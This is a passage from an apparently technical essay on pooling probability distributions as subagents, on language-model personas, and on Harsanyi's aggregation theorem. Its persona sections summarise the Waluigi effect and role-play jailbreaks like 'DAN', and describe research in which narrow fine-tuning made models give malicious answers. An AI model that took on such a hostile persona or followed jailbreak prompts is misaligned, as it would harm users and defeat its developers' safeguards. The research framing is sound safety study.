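The second expectation is minus the entropy of Pᵢ. The first is minus the average surprise of someone who believes Pᵢ while the outcomes come from P, and that surprise is the entropy of P plus the divergence between the two. This gives

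Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ)

A subagent therefore gains if the pool is more certain than the subagent by more than the difference between their distributions. The last three columns of the table are in nats and rounded.

| Distribution | Eat | Sleep | Play | Entropy | KL(P‖Pᵢ) | Gap for each subagent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleepy subagent | 0.7 | 0.299 | 0.001 | 0.618 | – | – |
| Playful subagent | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.299 | 0.618 | – | – |
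| Logarithmic pool | 0.953 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.222 | 0.308 | +0.087 |
| Linear pool | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.819 | 0.648 | −0.849 |

Under the logarithmic pool, about a quarter of the total probability moves from sleeping to eating, and the sleepy subagent gains 0.215 nats as a result. Another 0.023 moves from sleeping to playing, and the subagent loses 0.128 nats. Under the linear pool, the probability of eating does not increase, and the probability of playing is 15%.

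Both subagents gain if the sleepy one's weight is between about 0.42 and 0.58. At 0.6, the playful one loses 0.02 nats.

Lee and colleagues prove that examples like this exist for any number of subagents and any weights, provided there are at least three outcomes and no subagent has all the weight. Their construction resembles the mouse example. All the subagents strongly favour one shared outcome, and each has a private second choice that the others almost rule out. Pooling nearly eliminates the private choices and leaves the shared one.

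### Why some groups cannot all gain

With only two outcomes, no group can all gain. If xᵢ is the probability that subagent i gives to eating and x is the pool's, the welfare gap simplifies to

Δᵢ = (x − xᵢ) × log[ xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ) ]

A subagent gains only if the pool gives its favourite outcome a higher probability than the subagent does. But the logarithmic pool averages the subagents' log-odds, so its probability of eating always lies between their lowest and highest. If two subagents give eating probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the pool with equal weights gives it 0.79. The less confident subagent gains 0.08 nats and the more confident one loses 0.25. If they give eating 0.2 and 0.9, the pool gives it 0.6 and both lose, by 0.55 and 0.66 nats respectively.

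With a third outcome, every subagent can gain. The sleepy subagent is 2.3 times as likely to eat as to sleep, and the playful one is 700 times as likely. The pool's ratio, about 40, lies between them, as does its ratio for eating to playing. But the playful subagent's ratio is very high only for eating over sleeping, and the sleepy one's only for eating over playing. The pool's ratios are both fairly high, so it gives eating a higher probability than either subagent does.

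The impossibility also depends on defining each subagent's utility as the logarithm of its own probability. Lee and colleagues first consider subagents whose preferences are separate from their probabilities, and in that case pooling can benefit both subagents even with only two outcomes. Suppose one subagent almost always eats but would rather sleep, while the other almost always sleeps but would rather eat. An equal pool eats half the time and sleeps half the time, so both are better off.

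Under linear pooling, subagents with log-probability utilities cannot all gain, however many outcomes there are. Averaging different distributions produces a distribution with more entropy than their average entropy. This makes the weighted average of the gaps negative, and the divergence terms in the formula can only lower it further, so at least one subagent must lose.

In some groups, the subagents cannot all gain under logarithmic pooling either, whatever their weights. Suppose three subagents favour eating, sleeping and playing respectively, and each gives its favourite a probability of 0.9 and the other two outcomes 0.05 each. A subagent gains only if the pool gives its favourite more than 0.9, so at most one can gain. With equal weights, the pool gives each outcome a probability of one third, and every subagent loses 1.64 nats. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that if the pool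 is uniform, no subagent gains, and any subagent that is not itself uniform loses.

### Dividing a subagent further

A person's wish for comfort might itself combine a wish for food and a wish for rest. Lee and colleagues want their theory to apply at every such level, and it does for the pooled distribution. Suppose we replace the sleepy subagent, which has a weight of 0.5, with two parts weighted 0.25 each. The split is *compatible* if the logarithmic pool of the two parts reproduces the sleepy subagent. A compatible split leaves the mouse's overall distribution unchanged, because the weights are exponents in the pool and the parts' exponents add up to the original 0.5.

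The gains do not carry over. For example, the sleepy subagent is an equal pool of the two parts below.

| | Eat | Sleep | Play | Welfare gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleepy subagent | 0.700 | 0.299 | 0.001 | +0.09 |
| Tired part | 0.189 | 0.808 | 0.003 | −1.23 |
| Hungry part | 0.959 | 0.041 | 0.0001 | −0.15 |

The tired part loses because the mouse hardly ever sleeps. The hungry part loses because it was already more certain than the pool. Lee and colleagues prove that in any group whose members all gain, one can split a member so that one of its parts loses, without changing what the network does. Exact copies of a member that gains also gain, because each copy has the same welfare gap as the original. Parts that differ only slightly from such a member gain too.

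Lee and colleagues prove that making several copies of a network's own distribution and altering each a little usually fails to produce a group in which every member gains. To a first approximation, an altered copy gains if it is less certain than the pool and loses if it is more certain. The alterations have to cancel out in the pool, so if one copy is less certain, another is more certain and loses.

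However, the theorem applies only if at least one alteration shifts probability, on balance, towards outcomes that the pool makes more likely or towards outcomes that it makes less likely. The mouse's pool gives sleeping and playing the same probability, so an alteration can move a little probability from one to the other without meeting this condition. Suppose one near-copy gives 0.9527 to eating, 0.0260 to sleeping and 0.0213 to playing, and the other swaps the last two. Their pool is the same as before, and each near-copy gains about 0.0004 nats. The theorem therefore rules out most near-duplicates, but not all.

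Mutual gain is also robust to small changes in the network. If a distribution is the pool of subagents that all gain, then so is every distribution close enough to it, a property called *openness*. The proof multiplies each subagent's probability for an outcome by the ratio of the new pooled probability to the old one, then normalises. The adjusted subagents pool to the new distribution with the same weights, and their gains change only gradually. For example, if training raised the mouse's probabilities of sleeping and playing from 0.024 to 0.03 each, the adjusted subagents would still gain 0.012 nats each. Lee and colleagues use openness when they analyse how fine-tuning might strengthen an unwanted persona. Openness guarantees that a suitable set of subagents exists after a small change, but not that training alters a network's components in this way.

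### What each pool preserves

Statisticians and philosophers studied these rules as ways of combining experts' opinions long before anyone applied them to neural networks. One test of a rule is whether it gives the same result when the experts learn something before combining their opinions as when they learn it afterwards.

Suppose the mouse's wheel breaks, so it can no longer play. If each subagent rules out playing before we form the linear pool, the probability of eating is 0.850. If we form the linear pool first and then rule out playing, it is 0.824. The logarithmic pool gives 0.976 in either order. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) explains why the order doesn't affect the logarithmic pool, whatever the evidence. Updating on evidence multiplies each probability by a likelihood. In the pool, that likelihood appears once for each subagent, raised to the subagent's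 weight. Because the weights add up to one, these factors multiply to give the original likelihood. *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) proves that under certain regularity conditions no other pooling formula has this property. Without those conditions, other formulas have it too, and *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) describes them in full. Some of them use weights that vary with the opinions.

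Linear pooling, unlike logarithmic pooling, always gives the same probabilities whether we merge outcomes before or after pooling. Suppose we stop distinguishing between sleeping and playing and record only whether the mouse eats. Each subagent gives eating a probability of 0.7, so both kinds of pool give 0.7. If we instead merge sleeping and playing after pooling, the linear pool still gives eating a probability of 0.7, but the logarithmic pool gives 0.953. Dietrich and List report that with more than two possible worlds, linear pooling is the only rule that preserves unanimous opinions and makes the pooled probability of every event depend only on the subagents' probabilities for that event.

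Merging outcomes also removes the gains. If the only outcomes are "eat" and "don't eat", the sleepy and playful subagents are identical, and their welfare gap is zero. Whether a group gains therefore depends on how finely the modeller divides the outcomes. Similarly, the number of agents that Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds depends on which variables the model includes. For a language model, the outcomes could be single tokens or classes of tokens with the same meaning.

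Dietrich and List argue that logarithmic pooling is appropriate when the members all have the same information but interpret it differently, which plausibly describes subagents that receive the same input. When each member has private evidence, they recommend multiplying the probabilities without averaging. For instance, if several climate experts with independent evidence each give an event a probability of 0.9, the group should give it more than 0.9. Adding logits also multiplies the probabilities without averaging. Under that rule, the two components that each gave 0.7 to one of two options would produce a pooled probability of 0.84, and both would gain. The impossibility result for two outcomes therefore also depends on the weights adding up to one.

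Language models give another reason to use linear pooling. If each document in the training data has a single author, a model that matched the data perfectly would be a linear pool of the authors, weighted by how much each wrote. As the model processed a text, it would shift weight to the authors most likely to have written it. Shifting the weights also removes the mismatch in the broken-wheel example. Because the sleepy subagent gave playing a very low probability, its weight rises from 0.5 to 0.59 when playing turns out to be impossible, and the linear pool gives 0.824 in either order.

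### Too many ways to divide a network

Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution without zero probabilities is a logarithmic pool of any number of different subagents, with any fixed weights, as long as at least two of the weights are positive. A softmax never outputs an exact zero, so the theorem covers every ordinary language model. The proof chooses all the subagents but one freely, then calculates the last so that the pool comes out right. With two subagents and equal weights, the last one is

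P₁(o) ∝ P(o)² / P₂(o)

Suppose the mouse's network must contain a subagent that sleeps 80% of the time, eats 10% and plays 10%. The formula then gives a partner that eats 99.93% of the time, and the two together reproduce the behaviour of a mouse that sleeps 2% of the time. Lee and colleagues also prove that several subagents can be fixed in advance and the rest chosen to reproduce the network's behaviour, provided that none of the fixed subagents gives zero probability to something the network might do.

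An observer can therefore describe any language model as containing a benevolent subagent, a murderous one or both, just as one can describe Dennett's lectern as an agent that wants to stay where it is.

Requiring every subagent to gain excludes the heavy sleeper but still leaves a continuous range of possible pairs of subagents. For example, the mouse's distribution is an equal pool of the sleepy and playful subagents, which gain 0.087 nats each. It is also an equal pool of a subagent with probabilities of 0.843, 0.154 and 0.003 and another with the last two swapped, which gain 0.104 nats each. Every such pair gives the same output, so identifying the network's subagents requires other evidence, such as the results of interventions on its activations.

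### Is certainty a benefit?

A subagent can gain only if the pool has less entropy than it does, because a divergence is never negative. So if every subagent gains, the pool is more certain than each of them. Whether this is good for the subagents depends on what their probabilities represent.

If log Pᵢ is a subagent's utility, the subagent benefits when its favourite outcome becomes more certain. Its own distribution is then a poor baseline for judging the pool, because the subagent could do better without any partner. If the sleepy subagent ate every time, its expected utility would rise by 0.261 nats, three times as much as it gains from the pool. The gain from joining therefore comes partly from choosing less randomly. Lee and colleagues' proofs include a case where a subagent gains by pooling with a sharper version of itself.

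The probabilities could instead describe how often each thing should happen. Perhaps the sleepy subagent gives sleeping 0.299 because a mouse needs to sleep about 30% of the time. Under the pool, the mouse sleeps only 2% of the time, yet the formula still counts this as a gain for the subagent. *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) distinguishes two objectives that match these interpretations. An *evidence objective* is to maximise the expected log-probability of outcomes under the desired distribution, which is how a subagent's welfare is measured here. A *divergence objective* is to match the desired distribution, and it equals the evidence objective plus a reward for keeping the outcomes varied. If subagents had divergence objectives, none could gain from a pool, because each subagent's own distribution is already a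 perfect match for the one it desires.

Evidence objectives contain no term for information gain (*Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, 2021). Subagents with such objectives therefore do not value information for its own sake, unlike the mouse that sniffed.

Finally, the probabilities could be forecasts, which is how the literature on pooling usually treats them. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, compare the pool's score on the actual outcome with the weighted average of its members' scores. Under the logarithmic score, the logarithmic pool beats that average by the same amount whatever happens, and no other forecast guarantees a larger improvement. For the sleepy and playful subagents, the improvement is 0.308 nats whether the mouse eats, sleeps or plays. Any group whose members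 disagree can make this kind of gain, even when there are only two outcomes. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) cites evidence that logarithmic pooling also performs very well on real forecasts. But the gain is in accuracy for whoever uses the pooled forecast, and it does not mean that the forecasters like the outcome any better.

### One step, without a world-model

The theory covers a single time step, such as a language model's choice of its next token. Pooling subagents' choices one token at a time can produce different behaviour from pooling over whole texts, which is how *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) combines language models.

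Suppose two subagents each start a sentence with "food" or "politics" with equal probability. They agree on how a sentence about food should continue. After "politics" there are two possible continuations, and one subagent gives the first a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, while the other does the reverse. If they pool one token at a time, they start with "politics" half the time, because they agree on the first word. If they pool over whole sentences, each political sentence gets a low score because one subagent gives it a low probability, and the probability of "politics" falls to 0.375. Pooling over whole texts therefore makes subjects on which the subagents will later disagree less likely, which pooling one token at a time cannot do. However, it requires a normalising constant that sums over every possible text, which no computer can calculate exactly.

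The subagents also have no world-models. Each has one distribution over outcomes, which represents both what it expects and what it wants. The theory therefore can't distinguish two subagents that both want cheese but disagree about where it is from two that want to go to different corners. A subagent also can't choose something worse now to get something better later, so the theory leaves out plans over many steps, like those in the Sokoban networks.

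Lee and colleagues describe their analysis of personas as a theoretical baseline and do not claim to have identified a mechanism in any particular model. The subagents in a decomposition need not make sense to a human or correspond to a circuit in the network. Words such as "persona" are heuristic names for components of the probability model. If a network has components that combine in this way, the theorems limit how they can combine.

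## Are a language model's personas subagents?

A *persona* is a recognisable character or style of behaviour that a language model can produce, such as a patient tutor or a sneering villain. A chatbot trained to be polite can sometimes turn hostile after a short prompt. To explain this, Nardo (2023) conjectured in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* that training a model towards a trait makes the opposite trait easier to elicit. Nardo named the pattern after Waluigi, the malicious counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's games. The page *waluigi effect* on the forum LessWrong describes most "jailbreaks" as examples, including prompts that ask a chatbot to play "DAN", a character free of the chatbot's usual rules.

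Part of Nardo's argument is that polite text does not rule out a hostile character, who may be pretending, whereas one hostile reply rules out a sincerely polite character. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.9 to a sincere speaker and 0.1 to a pretender, and a pretender has a 5% chance of dropping the act in each reply and never resumes it. The probability that the act drops within 50 replies is then 0.09. However, each polite reply is also evidence of sincerity, and after 50 in a row the probability of a pretender is below 0.01. The argument is therefore strongest for pretenders who rarely drop the act.

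The reply *thoughts on the waluigi effect* suggests a limit to the conjecture. If a trait is simple and the training data already contain both it and its opposite, training towards the trait should not make the opposite easier to elicit.

### When one persona's gain forces another's

Lee and colleagues derive a version of the effect from their theory of logarithmic pools, treating each persona as one of the pooled distributions. A persona's *profile* v is the log-probability it gives to each outcome, minus the average of that log-probability under the pool. The inner product of two profiles is the average of their product under the pool. It is positive if the personas tend to favour the same outcomes and negative if one tends to favour outcomes that the other disfavours. The norm of a profile, ‖v‖, is the square root of its inner product with itself.

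If the personas' weights change by small amounts Δβᵢ, the pool's log-probabilities change by approximately Σ Δβᵢvᵢ. In their Theorem 19, Lee and colleagues raise the weight of a wanted persona H by δ and require the norm of the total change to stay within a tolerance ε. The inner product of the total change with v_H therefore cannot exceed ε‖v_H‖. H contributes δ‖v_H‖² to this inner product, so the other personas have to cancel any excess.

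Suppose the wanted persona's profile has norm 1, an opposed persona's profile has an inner product of −0.5 with it, and a third component is uniform, so its profile is zero. The wanted persona's weight rises by 0.10 under a tolerance of 0.04. The opposed persona must cancel at least 0.06, so its weight must rise by at least 0.06/0.5 = 0.12. The weights must sum to one, so the uniform component loses at least 0.22.

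The following numbers fit this case, for a model that gives either a kind or a hostile reply.

| | Probability of a kind reply | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted persona | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Opposed persona | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Uniform component | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Pool | 0.50 before, 0.52 after | 1 | 1 |

Hostile replies become slightly rarer in this example, even though the opposed persona gains weight. The theorem covers weights but not prompts, so it does not directly show what becomes easier to elicit. But suppose a jailbreak removed the wanted persona and kept the ratio of the other two personas' weights the same. The model would then be hostile 68% of the time, compared with 62% if the same jailbreak were applied before the change. In that sense, the example agrees with the conjecture.

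### What else can give way

The opposed persona's weight need not rise if a persona similar to the wanted one loses weight. Suppose a fourth persona has a profile 0.8 times the wanted one's. If its weight falls by the 0.10 that the wanted persona gains, the pool changes by only 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02, which is within the tolerance. The general inequality in Theorem 19 accounts for this by subtracting the contribution of any aligned persona that loses weight.

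The theorem also includes a special case, which assumes that only one persona is opposed and that no aligned persona loses weight, and concludes that the opposed persona must gain weight. Lee and colleagues count a persona as aligned if its inner product with the wanted one is zero or more, which includes the uniform component. The changes in weight add up to zero, so if no aligned persona loses weight while the wanted persona gains 0.10, the opposed persona must lose at least 0.10. The assumptions of the special case therefore contradict each other whenever the tolerance is tight enough to force the opposed persona's weight to rise. Letting components with an inner product of exactly zero lose weight, as the uniform component does above, would fix this.

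The tolerance also matters. Lee and colleagues show that a small change of norm ε has a KL divergence of about ε²/2 from the original pool, so a tolerance of 0.04 corresponds to 0.0008 nats. If the allowed divergence is 0.005 nats or more, the uniform component can supply the whole 0.10 and the opposed persona need not change. Lee and colleagues justify a tight limit on the grounds that it keeps the pool close enough that all its members can still gain, and that developers often penalise divergence during fine-tuning. But developers fine-tune a model to change its output. The weights also depend on how the modeller divides the network, since many sets of subagents produce the same output.

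### Eliciting a persona in order to suppress it

Theorem 21 supports bringing out the unwanted persona and then suppressing it. Let A be a set of bad outcomes with total probability 0.1, and let g be the function that equals 0.9 on A and −0.1 elsewhere. A small change in log-probabilities changes the probability of A by approximately the inner product of that change with g. The largest reduction in A's probability within a tolerance ε is ε times the norm of the part of g that the available profiles can reproduce.

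The norm of g is 0.30. Suppose the existing personas can reproduce a component of g with norm 0.18. With a tolerance of 0.04, they can reduce the probability of A by at most 0.0072. If eliciting a new persona adds a perpendicular direction that reproduces a further component of norm 0.24, the combined norm is 0.30 by Pythagoras's theorem, and the maximum reduction rises to 0.0120.

The advantage comes entirely from having one more direction of change. The new direction's contribution is squared, so its sign doesn't matter, and a new benevolent persona with exactly the opposite profile would help just as much. The new profile must also include something the existing ones cannot reproduce, and that part must correlate with A. Both conditions appear in the appendix but not in the main text. The comparison also omits the effects of eliciting the unwanted persona, which may use up divergence and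 temporarily make bad outcomes more likely. Finally, ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters directly rather than only reweighting a fixed list of personas, so the useful direction may already be available.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Much of the evidence on whether trained models contain anything like these components comes from *emergent misalignment*, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives their rates of such answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that they had fixed in advance. When the training prompts presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared.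 The model apparently learned something about the character who would write insecure code, as well as how to write it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training GPT-4o on bad advice in eight domains, such as health and car maintenance. Rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers also produced it. A reward carries much less information than a written example, so they suggest that training drew on a representation the model already had. The retrained model sometimes referred to itself in its reasoning as having a "bad boy persona".

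To look for that representation, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 2.1 million. They measured which features became more active on 44 test prompts after fine-tuning, steered the model with 1,000 of them, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds mainly to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed misalignment. The feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, but the models didn't give bad answers to the test questions until that share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Only 35 more training steps, on secure code, reduced misalignment to 0.1%.

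Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) extract a direction for a chosen trait without a dictionary of features. Their method needs only a plain-language description of the trait (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). The direction, called a *persona vector*, is the difference between the model's average activations on responses with the trait and on responses without it. Subtracting the vector suppresses the trait, and projecting training data onto the vector shows whether the data are likely to instil the trait. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) applied such a projection to 20 training sets with different amounts of false information. Within a subject area, the resulting dishonesty score generally rose with the amount of false information (median rank correlation 0.80). Across all 20 sets, however, the score's correlation with the misalignment that training produced was only 0.05. The projection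 can therefore rank similar datasets, but no single threshold separates safe data from harmful data.

Nadaf looked for the persona before any harmful training. He ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same response twice, first after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and then after one describing the speaker as cautious. Since the response was identical, any difference in its activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. The differences in four unrelated domains lay largely in a shared subspace, with an overlap of 0.51 compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. Removing this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random one had no effect. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour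 in the training data, so it may have prevented misalignment partly by preventing learning.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found comparable features in four open models. Steering Gemma 3 27B with a single feature made 62% of its answers misaligned, while fine-tuning produced at most 35% in any of the models. Only a fifth of the features they selected as promising had such an effect, but features chosen at random had almost none.

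### When suppression backfires

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice while steering their activations away from the misaligned persona.

| Model | No steering | Steered away from the persona | Steered in a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5–19.4% |
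| 32 billion parameters | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

Misalignment rose in all three training runs at each size. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the training data push the model along the persona's direction, and that when steering pushes it back, the optimiser compensates by moving it further along that direction. This seems to conflict with Nadaf's result, but Nadaf repeatedly removed a whole subspace, which a model cannot learn to offset as it can a constant push. The two experiments also used different models and fine-tuning methods.

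This is compensation in a real network, and it loosely resembles Theorem 19. In the theorem, promoting one persona strengthens its opposite because the output must stay nearly the same. But here the data reward bad advice, and suppressing a persona strengthens that same persona.

Eliciting a persona during training can also help to avoid it. *Inoculation prompting* adds an explicit request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts and omits it when people use the model. Drake and Eberstadt found that this reduced the misalignment caused by insecure code from 4.75% to zero. They explain that the model can then predict the training data without adopting the persona. Chen and colleagues' *preventative steering* adds the persona vector during fine-tuning for a similar reason. Both methods elicit a persona in order to avoid it, as Theorem 21 recommends, but they work by removing the pressure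 to learn it rather than by adding a direction to suppress later.

### Do opposed traits rise together?

In most of these experiments, when one trait strengthens, its opposite weakens. When Vetter and colleagues trained models on harmful advice, features for manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreaks became more active, while those for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active.

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of the conjecture. The researchers trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards each pole of six cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism. Each training question described an everyday situation and offered two actions. At several stages, the researchers told the model which pole to follow and checked whether it did. The models could follow either pole at first, but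 training made the opposite pole increasingly hard to elicit. This happened with several training methods and extended to topics outside the training data. Free-form answers showed the same decline, but later.

When a trained model failed to follow the opposite pole, it usually also failed to recognise which answer matched that pole, though the experiments do not show that one failure caused the other. When Dierking and colleagues retrained the Llama models only to recognise the matching answers, their ability to follow either pole rose from near zero to over 90%, and they largely kept their trained default. This quick recovery does not mean that the opposite pole had become easier to elicit than before training, when the models already followed both poles well.

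The standard training objective gives a reason to expect this result. With a penalty for diverging from the base model, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(βr), where r is the reward and a higher β means a weaker penalty. If every response for one pole has a reward at least Δ higher than every response for the other, the odds of the first pole grow by a factor of at least exp(βΔ). For βΔ = 3, an even split becomes at least 95 to 5. The penalty limits the shift towards the higher-reward pole but does not reverse it.

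Developers who want to keep both poles can add a penalty for departing from a chosen mix. Dierking and colleagues prove that the optimal mix is then a logarithmic pool of the chosen mix and the mix that training would produce without the penalty. For example, pooling 99–1 and 50–50 with equal weights gives about 91–9.

Two smaller results fit the same pattern. *PERSONA* (2026) steered a safety-trained model towards an antisocial trait, but the trait's score rose only from 7.7 to 12.6 out of 100. The same method raised carelessness, which safety training does not target, by 81 points. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied how a model picks up a trait from a teacher model's apparently unrelated output, such as lists of numbers. The researchers gave the teacher two colour traits at once. Relative to a control, one trait rose and the other fell in 58% of the pairs that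 the model represented as opposed, compared with 22% of the pairs it represented as similar.

These experiments do not contradict Theorem 19, because they did not hold the output nearly fixed. They are evidence against the broader conjecture, at least for traits that a prompt can name. Some role-play prompts may still work better on a model with strong safety training. A fair test would compare how well the same jailbreaks work before and after that training.

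### What would make a persona a subagent?

A persona should have a representation that researchers can separate from the rest of the network if it is to count as a real subagent. The steering and removal experiments give partial evidence that personas do, since changing one direction or a small subspace changes behaviour on many unrelated questions. But researchers disagree about whether there is one misaligned persona or several. Nadaf found that separately trained misaligned models shared a direction with a similarity of 0.90. Drake and Eberstadt corrected for directions in which activations vary a lot anyway, and measured similarities of 0.27 or less between the directions that four kinds of harmful data produced. Removing a model's own direction reduced its misalignment from about 21% to 10%, while removing the direction derived from another dataset had no such effect.

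A chatbot's usual assistant character is the best candidate for a single, distinct persona. Some conversations make the model drift away from this character, which *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links to one direction in the activations. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) examines which texts a model labels as its own when it plays different characters. The assistant served as a reference point for these judgements, and none of 22 substitute characters could replace it.

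A subagent should also have stable preferences of its own. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reserves the word "persona" for a stable profile that one can recognise again, and notes that many of the characters a model plays may not qualify. Misaligned models show a common tendency across topics, but their behaviour is uneven. Wang and colleagues found that different training data led to different kinds of misbehaviour, and that no single feature reproduced any model's pattern. Changing the format of the conversation can also change how often a model misbehaves. These studies count harmful answers, but they do not offer a persona choices between outcomes to test whether it ranks them consistently across wordings and tasks, or whether it gives anything up to get what it prefers.

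Finally, Kenton and colleagues define an agent as something that adapts when its actions have different effects, so a subagent should do this too. Studies of personas have not shown that personas adapt in this way. They mostly score replies to questions, and the replies have no consequences that an experimenter could alter. The compensation that Drake and Eberstadt observed is a response by the training process, not by the persona.

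An experiment could test whether the misaligned persona has a goal or is only a fixed habit. Researchers would activate the persona in a model that controls a simulated system, then change which command causes harm and tell the model about the change. If the persona has a goal, the model would switch to the new harmful command, whereas with a fixed habit it would keep issuing the old one. If it has a goal, removing the persona's direction should also stop the model from pursuing harm while leaving it able to operate the system.

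## When does a group of agents have a single utility function?

A network that contains several subagents may lack a utility function, even if each subagent has stable preferences. Economists encountered the same problem in families, firms and electorates, and their best-known result gives conditions under which a group must act like a single utility maximiser.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered a group that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and whose members each satisfy them too. Everyone agrees on the probabilities. One further condition, the *ex-ante Pareto principle*, links the group's preferences to those of its members. If every member finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group, and if at least one member also strictly prefers it, so does the group.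 The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with positive weights:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the proof with fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each person's utility is set to 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a 60% chance of a banana (otherwise a coconut), so an apple has a utility of 0.6 for her. A strawberry has a utility of 0.5 for Bob. The group's utility is 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts. It is w if Ann gets a banana and Bob a coconut, and v if Bob gets the banana and Ann the coconut. The problem is to find the group's utility if Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry.

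1. Compare two plans that depend on a coin. Under the first, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. Under the second, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Each person has the same 50–50 gamble under both plans, so each is indifferent, and therefore so is the group.
2. The group maximises expected utility, so the two plans have equal expected utility. Since two coconuts count for nothing, the utility of "apple and strawberry" equals the utility of "apple and coconut" plus that of "coconut and strawberry".
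3. If Bob has a coconut either way, the group must agree with Ann that an apple is as good as a 60% chance of a banana. "Apple and coconut" is therefore worth 0.6w. By the same reasoning, "coconut and strawberry" is worth 0.5v.

The answer is 0.6w + 0.5v, a weighted sum of Ann's utility and Bob's. Someone who cares about equality may object to the first step. Under the first plan Ann and Bob always do well or badly together, while under the second one of them always does better than the other. The Pareto principle requires the group to ignore this difference. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several philosophers who reject the principle for uncertain prospects.

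The theorem does not determine the weights. If we measured Ann's utility from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, her weight would fall to a tenth of its value and the group would choose as before. Ann's own choices don't show how much her banana should count against Bob's. For a network, the weights would only describe which subagents influence its behaviour most.

A logarithmic pool uses the same weighted sum but then applies a softmax to it. The mouse with a sleepy and a playful subagent eats with probability 0.953, whereas a group that maximised the sum would eat every time.

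### When members disagree about the facts

Harsanyi assumed that all members of the group assign the same probabilities to events. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1979, and Philippe Mongin in the 1990s, that his result depends heavily on this assumption. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) summarises this line of work as showing that, when beliefs differ, a group with a single belief and a single utility function cannot both respect every unanimous preference and take all its members' tastes into account.

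*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the difficulty with a small example. A robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each have a utility of 30 for a whole cake, 20 for half and 0 for none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. They could agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green. Each would then expect a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from half a cake.

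A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities cannot carry out this bet, because it would give Alice all of a red cake only if her share of the weight were at least 2/3, and Bob all of a green cake only if her share were at most 1/3.

| Rule | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, Alice's share below 1/3 (Bob gets everything) | 0 | 30 |
| Fixed weights, Alice's share between 1/3 and 2/3 (equal halves) | 20 | 20 |
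| Fixed weights, Alice's share above 2/3 (Alice gets everything) | 30 | 0 |
| The bet | 27 | 27 |

Economists call this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*, because Alice and Bob want the same bet for incompatible reasons. The bet produces a total utility of 30 whatever the colour, while halving the cake produces 40. One solution is for the group to respect unanimous preferences only where the members agree on the relevant probabilities. A version of Harsanyi's theorem then holds again, in which the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its belief is a weighted average of their beliefs, as in a linear pool. With equal weights on the two utilities, such a group would halve the cake.

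The problem remains when beliefs are vaguer, with each member having a set of probability distributions instead of one and preferring an option only if every distribution in the set favours it. An earlier result showed that the group can then take everyone's tastes into account only if the members have at least one distribution in common. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* proves that, under a variant of the Pareto principle, an impossibility can arise even when members have identical sets.

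### Weights that follow the better predictor

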